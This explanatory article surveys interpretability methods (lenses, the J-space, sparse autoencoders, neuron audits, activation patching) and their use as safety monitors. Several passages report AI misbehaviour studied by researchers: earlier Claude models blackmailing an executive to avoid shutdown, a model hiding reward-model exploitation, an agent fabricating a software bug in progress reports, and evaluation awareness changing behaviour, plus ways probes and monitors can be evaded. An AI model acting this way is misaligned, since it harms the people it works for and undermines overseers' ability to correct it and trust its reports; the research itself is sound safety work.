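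A monitor can work without passing these tests, because it only needs a signal that reliably accompanies the behaviour. But if the model doesn't use that signal, the two may stop occurring together when the inputs or the model change. Training a model against a probe can also make the probe fail, because the model may learn to keep the behaviour while changing the activations that the probe reads.

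## Lenses that turn intermediate layers into words

A lens turns an activation from the middle of a model into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a researcher reads the tokens with the highest scores. Unlike a probe, which can only detect a concept it was trained to detect, a lens doesn't need a concept chosen in advance.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A writer called Nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a forum post in 2020. It takes the table that normally converts a model's final vector into token scores and applies it to the vector *h* from an earlier layer:

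logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*))

Here *W* is the table and norm is the rescaling step just before it. The calculation works because the residual stream's vectors have the same number of entries at every layer. It gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

*J-Space* (2026), an article published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies this to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". At layer 15 and for some layers after it, the top tokens are ones like "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29.

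The logit lens often prints gibberish for early layers because they don't represent concepts in the form that the final table converts to the right words. Suppose a toy model's vectors have two numbers. An early layer represents "spider" as (1, 0), and later layers turn this into (0, 1), which the table converts to "spider". If the table converts (1, 0) to "been", the logit lens will print "been" at the early layer, even though that layer already represents "spider".

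The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*A h* + *b*))

In the toy model, a matrix *A* that swaps the two numbers would fix the problem. In a real model, training adjusts *A* and *b* until the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to the model's final ones. This requires no labeled examples, because the model's own output is the target.

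This target is poorly suited to finding intermediate steps. If the right answer is "8", the lens gets a better match by printing "8" than "spider", so training rewards it for skipping to the answer whenever it can predict it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the answer, and that even the logit lens was more useful for inspecting a model's internal steps.

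The tuned lens is still useful for other tasks. Belrose and colleagues used it to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack the model, because these change how the predictions develop from layer to layer. But the method needs many weights. Each place a researcher wants to read needs its own lens, and each lens has about 16.8 million weights if the model's vectors have 4,096 numbers.

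Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, cut this to about 530,000 weights by building the correction from two thin matrices. They also saved memory by comparing probabilities for only some of the tokens. This let them train 482 lenses for a 70-billion-weight version of LLaMA, covering the outputs of attention and neurons as well as the residual stream. Their injection detector had an average AUROC of 0.997 on the five tasks where the original detector had been nearly perfect.

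The lenses that need less compute lose some accuracy in early layers. On the small model GPT-2, they picked the same top token as a full tuned lens 89 per cent of the time at the last layer but only 57 per cent at the first. Pettyjohn and colleagues also found that the part of a model where a behaviour is easiest to detect may be a bad place to change it. In a model with 8 billion weights, the outputs of the neuron blocks showed the least sign of toxic language, but altering those outputs reduced toxic language the most.

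### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to find the words a model is in a position to say, whether or not it is about to say them. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how small changes in an activation affect the model's output. Slightly increasing one number in a token's activation slightly changes the final-layer vectors for that token and all later tokens. The Jacobian is a matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*th number of a final-layer vector changes as the *j*th number of the activation changes.

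The researchers calculated Jacobians on 1,000 prompts similar to pre-training text. For each layer, they averaged them over the prompts, over every token *t* where a change could start, and over every token *t*′ at or after it:

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, *t*)

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*J h*))

If *J* leaves the activation unchanged, this is the logit lens. Otherwise, *J* replaces all the remaining layers by converting the activation into the form that the final table takes as input.

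The averaging is the main difference from looking at a single prompt. Suppose that pushing an activation in some direction raises the score of "spider" by 2 in each of ten contexts, and raises the score of "eight" by 5 but only in the one context that asks about legs. "Eight" gains more in that context, but averaged over all ten, "spider" gains 2 and "eight" gains 0.5. The average therefore keeps the direction's general effect on what the model is disposed to say and mostly removes effects specific to one question.

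On the Gemma prompt about webs, the J-lens in *J-Space* shows "spiders" from layer 21, several layers before the logit lens does, and then words like "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. This is only one prompt, but it fits the general pattern in Claude, where Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree closely in the last several layers and that the J-lens gives readable results earlier. They still consider the logit lens quite useful because it picks up much of the same content, though less reliably. Both lenses take little compute. Once someone has calculated *J* for a layer, each J-lens reading takes one extra matrix multiplication.

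### The J-space

The J-lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so researchers could describe almost any activation as a mixture of thousands of these directions, but that description would be useless. In practice only a few directions are strongly active at once, so Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be made by adding a small number of token directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Any activation then has a J-space part, the closest such mixture, and a remainder.

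Under the original definition, every layer of the network has a J-space, but Barez and colleagues use the name for the range of layers where the lens works best. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space's contents are meaningful from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. After that, the lens mostly shows the next token.

The J-space part of an activation is small. The researchers built concept vectors by subtracting averages, as Lindsey did to inject thoughts, and found that a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of a vector's variance lay in the J-space. To test whether this small part mattered, they asked the model to think of a sport and name it. The J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the "Soccer" direction for the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

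They repeated this across 14 categories, swapping one part of the concept vectors at a time and scaling both parts to the same size. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. The researchers built the J-lens from effects on output, so some link between it and the model's words was bound to appear. But that doesn't explain why the other 93 per cent of a concept's representation had so little effect on what the model reported.

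### Swapping an unspoken thought

A stronger test is whether the model uses the J-space for steps it never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answered "8", and the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to "6". In a rhyming couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" before the model had written any of the second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

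On 50 questions with an unspoken step, swapping the concept in that step for a random one from the same category produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping "spider" worked at earlier layers than swapping "8", which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the "spider" swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contains some "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

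The same change can also affect several kinds of answer. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), swapping "France" for "China" in prompts about France changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese, the continent to Asia and the currency to the yuan. This was one of the better cases. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed most often when the original concept was weak in the lens before the swap, as number words were. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them there in a way that doesn't match the tokens.

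### What survives without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active token directions at each token across a band of layers, but spared the directions for words the model was likely to say next. Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently, classified sentiment, judged grammar, found answers in a passage and did well on multiple-choice exams. With the widest band, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell to nearly zero. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

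On mathematics problems, suppression did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers interpret this to mean that a written chain of thought holds intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

They describe the tasks that survive as automatic and the ones that fail as flexible. In one example with a Spanish passage, replacing "Spanish" with "French" made the model say that the passage was in French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, the model wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text.

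Tasks don't divide as neatly as these examples suggest. Performance on multiple-choice questions about facts held up under the suppression, but TriviaQA, a quiz with free-form answers, was among the tasks where performance fell below Haiku's level. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define "automatic" as whatever doesn't need it. That would make the claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space true by definition.

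Their training experiment is better evidence because it started from a prediction. If a model's silent reasoning uses words it could say, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change how it acts without interruption. The researchers stopped Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report its progress. Its dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" from the trained model raised its score to 0.22, while removing them from the original model did not change its score.

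### Comparison with a theory of consciousness

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of human consciousness that Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, many specialised brain systems work in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that all these systems can read. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

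Gurnee and colleagues point to a similar pattern in Claude, which can report the contents of its J-space and use them for many tasks. It can also hold something there when asked. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens but not in the copied text. They also looked for broadcasting and found that a few attention heads specialise in passing J-space content between tokens. Switching off the top 1 per cent of these heads cut the model's reports of an injected thought from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not reduce them.

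The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, who helped turn Baars's idea into a theory about neurons, and Lionel Naccache responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, calling the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They distinguish between making information available throughout a system and monitoring one's own states, and think the J-space provides clear evidence of the first and preliminary signs of the second.

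Their draft also raised two objections that led to new experiments. One was that the first version of the paper hadn't shown ignition in Claude. Ignition is the jump seen in the brain when a stimulus near the threshold of awareness either enters the workspace or doesn't. The Anthropic team then gave the model blends of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the J-space becomes meaningful, it settled on one country or the other.

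The second objection was that 25 active concepts seemed too many, since people can hold only three or four items in working memory. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, almost every animal on the list appeared in the J-space early on, including ones the model had not read yet. The 25 directions therefore often represent one topic rather than 25 separate thoughts.

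Another difference is that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, which a transformer has only in the sense that it can read what it has already written. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, so any sense of self would be very different from a person's. Their expertise makes their support significant, but it isn't independent, because they helped develop the theory that the finding favours, and Anthropic showed them drafts and ran tests at their suggestion.

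None of the experiments establishes whether Claude feels anything, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of subjective experience to dissolve once scientists can explain conscious information processing in enough detail, but many people reject that philosophical commitment.

### The blackmail test

The J-lens has a more practical use in safety tests. In one test Anthropic designed earlier, a model works as an email assistant in a simulated company. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Some earlier Claude models threatened to reveal the affair. Sonnet 4.5 never did so in 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the test.

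The lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" as Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" as it read about the shutdown. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. To find out whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 such tokens, including "scenario", "simulation" and "mock", and ran the test another 180 times. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of the new runs, or 7 per cent.

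The model's suspicion that it was being tested was therefore one reason it behaved well, but probably not the main one, because it still refused in 93 per cent of runs and usually gave ethical reasons. The result agrees with Anthropic's earlier experiment, in which subtracting an evaluation-awareness direction from Sonnet 4.5 also increased misbehaviour. But the removed tokens included "experiment" and "testing", which a model may need for thinking about other things.

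The readings also need careful interpretation. The word "blackmail" in the unaltered model's J-space shows that the model had recognised the opportunity, but it didn't blackmail anyone. A monitor that treated the word as a plan would have raised a false alarm.

The lens can also pick up goals that a model's answers don't reveal. Researchers trained one model to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens even for unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a comparison model, or when researchers used the logit lens instead.

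### What the lens can miss

In the first third of the layers, the J-lens mostly shows noise. Those layers may not contain any concepts that can be put into words, or the average *J* may be too crude to cover so many remaining layers. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell which. Even in later layers, they sometimes couldn't make sense of the top tokens.

Some of the noise may come from the averaging. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that a small share of the pairs of tokens *t* and *t*′ carries most of the signal, and proposes leaving the other pairs out of the average. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours directions whose effects are strong and consistent across the text. They argue that this preference explains the earlier results, but take no position on whether it is related to a global workspace. Because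 of this preference, the lens may miss a concept that is present in the model.

The standard recipe also fails on looped models, which pass activations through some layers more than once. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports that on two looped models, using the final state as the target, as on an ordinary transformer, gave unusable readings. Choosing different targets fixed this, and swapping concepts then changed the models' answers as expected.

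A more basic limitation is that the lens can name only concepts that fit in one token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea without a short name may not appear clearly. The list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. "Fake" appeared when Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and also when Opus 4.6 was itself about to fabricate a software bug. A reader has to work out from the context who is deceiving whom. Programs that describe activations in sentences can express such relationships, but they take more computation to run and may invent details.

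The most serious gap for safety may be behaviour that doesn't use the J-space. Claude tracks the length of a line to place line breaks, but no number appears in the lens unless someone asks for the count. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could become equally automatic if training reinforced it enough, and the J-lens might then show no sign of it.

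## Splitting activations into features

The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in one token. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by learning a list of features from a model's activations. A person or another model then names the features. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because individual neurons, and individual numbers in an activation, seemed to mix several concepts.

### More concepts than dimensions

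Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers, but the model needs to represent three concepts. If each concept had a number to itself, there would be no room for the third. The model can instead use three directions that are 120 degrees apart:

cat = (1, 0)

tax = (−0.5, 0.87)

rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Its drawback is that neither number stands for just one concept. The first rises for "cat" and falls for "tax" and "rain", while the second rises for "tax" and falls for "rain".

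The model can still tell the concepts apart if they appear one at a time. For a text about cats, the activation is (1, 0), which has a dot product of 1 with "cat" and −0.5 with the other two. A neuron that turns negative results into zero removes the two −0.5 errors. But a text about cats and taxes gives (0.5, 0.87), which scores only 0.5 for each of those two concepts, half of what it should. All three concepts together add up to (0, 0), the same activation as for a text with none of them.

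*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) calls this problem interference. It reports that in toy models the most common and important concepts tend to get their own dimensions, while rarer ones share. That makes sense, because two rare concepts seldom occur together. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tighter arrangement, with five concepts stored in two numbers, where "dog" and "heart" together could look like "apple".

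Large models have room for many more concepts. Vectors in the larger DeepSeek-V4 model have 7,168 numbers each. Two random vectors of that size, scaled to length 1, usually have a dot product of about 0.01 in magnitude. A model could therefore store far more than 7,168 concepts with little interference, as long as only a few are active at once.

Splitting an activation into concepts means working backwards from a sum to its parts. The activation (2, 0) could be 2 × cat or 3 × cat + 1 × tax + 1 × rain, because "tax" and "rain" together subtract 1 from the first number and cancel out in the second. Infinitely many combinations give the same activation, and arithmetic alone doesn't determine which is right. Researchers pick the one with the fewest concepts, assuming that any one piece of text involves only a few of the concepts the model represents.

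### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to make this choice. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a list of feature strengths *f*, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximate copy of the activation, *ĥ*:

*f* = max(0, *E h* + *b*)

*ĥ* = *D f* + *c*

Training sets the matrices *E* and *D* and the constants *b* and *c*. The list *f* is usually many times longer than *h*, and each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. Training tries to make this quantity small:

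loss = |*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + …)

The squared difference penalises an inaccurate copy, while the sum penalises using many features or using them strongly, and λ sets the weight of the sum. Researchers also fix the length of *D*'s columns, because otherwise the network could avoid the sum's penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

In the toy model, suppose the rows of *E* and the columns of *D* are the three concept directions, and *b* and *c* are zero. For (2, 0), the encoder calculates 2, −1 and −1 and turns the negative numbers into zeros. The decoder then returns 2 × cat, which is a perfect copy with a penalty of 2λ. Strengths of 3, 1 and 1 would give the same copy but with a penalty of 5λ.

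The autoencoder needs only a large collection of activations, not a list of concepts, which makes it useful for finding concepts that a researcher wouldn't have thought to build a probe for. But the loss favors short descriptions, and the shortest description isn't always the one the model uses. Suppose a model represents a lion by adding an "animal" direction and a "lion" direction, at right angles to each other and each with a strength of 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. The autoencoder may therefore use the single feature for lions and learn an "animal" feature that activates for dogs and horses but not for lions.

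This is known as absorption, and Barez and colleagues list it among the failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicate features and dead ones that never activate. It's a serious problem for a monitor, because someone who tested the "animal" feature on dogs and horses would find that it worked and then miss every lion.

The penalty also makes the features too weak. If λ is 0.2, the loss for (2, 0) is lowest when the strength of "cat" is 1.9, not 2. Some newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

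### Naming the features

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. The median neuron itself scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and obtained the 30 million features that Amodei mentioned in his essay. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, its online research journal, the company warned against reading too much into features that looked relevant to safety. A model needs to represent lying to understand a novel, so a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies.

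Nobody can name 30 million features by hand, so researchers usually collect the passages where a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. The resulting label can easily be too broad or miss the main pattern. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemma 2 models. The first label for one feature was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The passages were about troubleshooting, but it mattered more that they were in informal French.

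Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a program that tests each feature's label. It writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is correct and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, runs them through the model and revises the label according to the results. On the French feature, every revised label mentioned French. On another feature, the program couldn't determine whether the label should be computer code or scientific writing, so it reported that the feature had more than one meaning.

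The program ran up to four rounds of revision and ranked all the labels on seven measures. A revised label came first for 64 per cent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 per cent with Claude 4 Sonnet. If five labels were equally good, one of the four revised labels would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance, so the French example is better evidence that revision helps. In that example, the first label had missed something that anyone can check.

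Researchers also test a feature's label by steering the model with the feature's direction, which they take from the decoder. When Anthropic steered Claude with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes the same steps for an 8-billion-weight model from Meta: train an autoencoder, have a program label the features, then change them and see what the model writes. Goodfire also found that an autoencoder trained on chat conversations gave the most effective features for chat applications, so the features researchers find depend partly on the text they choose, as well as on the model.

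A monitor needs a feature that activates whenever the concept is present. A successful steering test doesn't establish this, because it only shows what happens when someone turns the feature up.

### Probes, random seeds and untrained networks

DeepMind's interpretability team ran into that difference when it built classifiers from a few features and found that they mostly did no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. A likely reason is that a probe can use the whole activation, while the classifier has only what the autoencoder kept. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 but occurs at one token in 100,000. Leaving it out adds about 0.00001 to the average squared error, so training puts almost no pressure on the autoencoder to learn a feature for it. Many concepts that matter for safety are probably rare in ordinary text. A probe's developer can avoid this problem by deliberately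 collecting examples of the rare concept.

The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. If the features were simply the model's own concepts, two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different seeds should find the same ones. Researchers test this by looking for a close match in the second autoencoder for each feature direction in the first. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds among the method's known failures, and it may be one reason why teams that mapped the same model got different results.

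The lion example suggests why features can change from one seed to another. An "animal" feature that includes lions and one that excludes them can both belong to lists with a low loss, and chance may decide which one training finds. An unstable feature can still be good for steering, since its direction has the same effect on the model whether or not another run finds it. But a researcher who claims that a model "has" a certain concept should at least check that the feature turns up again with another seed.

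An untrained network is a stricter control because its weights are random and it has learned nothing. Yet Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, cite many reports of plausible explanations for such networks, produced by tools including sparse autoencoders, probes, feature attribution and even causal analyses.

Part of the explanation may lie in the text. A random network still turns the word "dog" into much the same activation each time it appears, so an autoencoder can learn a "dog" feature and a language model can label it correctly, even though the label describes a pattern in English that the network never learned. Some features of trained models clearly do reflect what the models learned, but the usual scores, averaged over many features, often don't distinguish them from features that only reflect patterns in the text.

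The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard software found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions. These were false positives, which arose because the researchers had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. The same thing can happen to someone who searches 30 million features for signs of deception. If one irrelevant feature in 1,000 passes the test by chance, the search will turn up about 30,000 irrelevant features.

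Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and to test it against definite alternatives. They also want to know whether the evidence could single out one explanation, which was the difficulty with (2, 0). Some of this is easy to adopt. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's program, for instance, already corrects for the number of features it tests. Repeating an analysis on an untrained network takes more computing, but it's worth doing to avoid a false discovery.

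### Going back to the neurons

The case for autoencoders also assumed that individual neurons could not be interpreted. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that most neurons have an intelligible function, and that researchers, including himself, had misread the examples that convinced them otherwise.

The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and a 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote described it as mixing unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes inhibit it. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects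 cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common.

With enough imagination, people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. The V shape is a better explanation than a similarity found that way because it also covers pictures outside the original pair. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, which the V shape can also explain.

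Cammarata's experiments with new versions of InceptionV1 are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data the same, but changed its architecture in ways that other developers had introduced to help deep layers learn. In the new versions, between 99 and 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had made the original mix concepts, this shouldn't have happened, since the new versions had no more neurons.

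He also trained the model at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. If superposition were the cause, neurons in the small versions should each have responded to unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader concepts, such as cars in general, while neurons in the larger versions responded to particular kinds of car. This is a good test of the theory for image recognition, but it can't settle whether the theory holds for language models.

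In language models, Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy" and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other neurons seemed mixed because of the tools used to study them. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool analysed only the preceding text, while the neuron often fired because "boat" was about to come next. Mowshowitz quotes another case, in which a neuron fired on "pr", on strings of code in web addresses and on some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the web addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words.

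### Why 1.7 per cent and 90 per cent don't compare

The essay's best-known figures warrant some caution. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of those neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

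A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two results together, so its activation can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its vector instead of adding it. A neuron that responds to France when its activation is positive and to tennis when it is negative would count as having two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81 per cent of neurons would have two clean poles.

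The new audits also measure something different. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron, and the project scored how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. A neuron with a clear function would score poorly if GPT-4 described it badly. In the new audits, researchers use much better tools to count a neuron's functions. The count depends on how weak an activation has to be before they ignore it, and on what they treat as one function. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

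So the jump from 1.7 to 90 per cent combines a new model, a new unit, better tools and an easier criterion. Using the 70 per cent figure for GPT-2 XL instead removes only the change of model. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, but a different judgement of what counts as one meaning could easily change the figure by more. Cammarata acknowledges most of this, calling the essay a working hypothesis and warning readers not to treat the percentage as precise.

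In November, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) published firmer measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though the paper concedes that some were "genuinely polysemantic".

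They also tested written descriptions of the neurons. A language model that had read a description could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the test lenient. The label "religion" would probably do well even for a neuron that responded only to the Gospel of John. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from the description. The guessed values undid 73 per cent as much of the damage from switching the neuron off as the best possible replacement would have.

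### Replies from other researchers

Some researchers favored neurons before Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. This removes one of the main reasons to train an autoencoder, though a sparse description isn't always readable.

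As part of a fellowship at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" both times, though its inputs look like an arbitrary mixture. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

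This is perhaps the most useful idea in the dispute, because it gives "one job" a meaning that researchers can measure. But a reader can't tell from the neuron alone which John the model is representing, and also needs to know what else is active.

In their second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind's team got similar results with autoencoder features, which suggests that a readable unit is rarely the best detector, however it was found. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods.

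*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity result more directly. It measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one neuron a second, a person would take more than three days to read that many for a single token.

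The challenge also applies to the model that Goodfire tested. Tigges and colleagues had left one always-on expert out of their count. With that expert included, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 per cent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, 12 per cent were enough. These results show that an explanation in terms of neurons gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron becomes easier to read. They don't refute the claim that a typical neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

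Superposition would remain even if every neuron represented exactly one feature. The Gemma figures imply that the largest model has about 1.3 million neurons, and they all add their output to a residual stream that is only a few thousand numbers wide, so their directions have to overlap. Methods that read the residual stream, as most probes do, would still have to separate mixtures of features.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was less impressed than many of the essay's readers. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose, and several of its examples still looked to him like mixtures of meanings. The "do it yourself" neuron may illustrate his concern. Its history explains why it combines its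 meanings, but someone who knew only that it detected "iy" would not have predicted the phrase.

His more serious objection, which Hindustan Times reports, is that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. To take a deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects might, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, and a list of what each neuron does separately wouldn't show what any pair does together.

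Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. Each neuron that researchers explain limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so a complete map might be easier to get than a reliable account of "deception" alone. He calls the strongest version of this claim highly speculative. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts the understood share of the best models' inner workings below 0.01 per cent. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent could both be roughly right, because researchers could describe most neurons in one line each and still know very little about how millions of them combine to produce an answer.

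## Tracing how an answer is computed

Researchers study how a model's parts work together by tracing how it computes a single answer. They look for a circuit, meaning the parts that carry out one computation and the links between them. The basic tool is activation patching, which they also use to test whether a model relies on what a probe has found.

### Copying activations from one prompt to another

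A language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", it should continue with "John". To find out whether an attention head affects the model's answer, a researcher runs the model on both prompts and saves the head's output from the second run. She then runs the first prompt again, replaces the head's output with the saved one, and lets the later layers run on it.

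Suppose the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John" is 3 on the first prompt and −3 on the second. If the replacement lowers the difference from 3 to 1, that head accounts for 2 of the 6 points between the prompts. The researcher can also patch a single link by changing only what one part receives from another.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues point out in *MIB* (2025) that the choice of second prompt largely determines what the experiment measures. If the researcher had used a random name instead, she would have found the parts that make the model choose Mary over that random name, which is a different task. Patching has an advantage over adding noise or setting a head's output to zero, because the model actually produces the saved output on some prompt.

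Exact patching is slow, since finding a whole circuit takes a separate run for every link. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a few runs:

estimated effect = (activation on second prompt − activation on first) · gradient of the score difference

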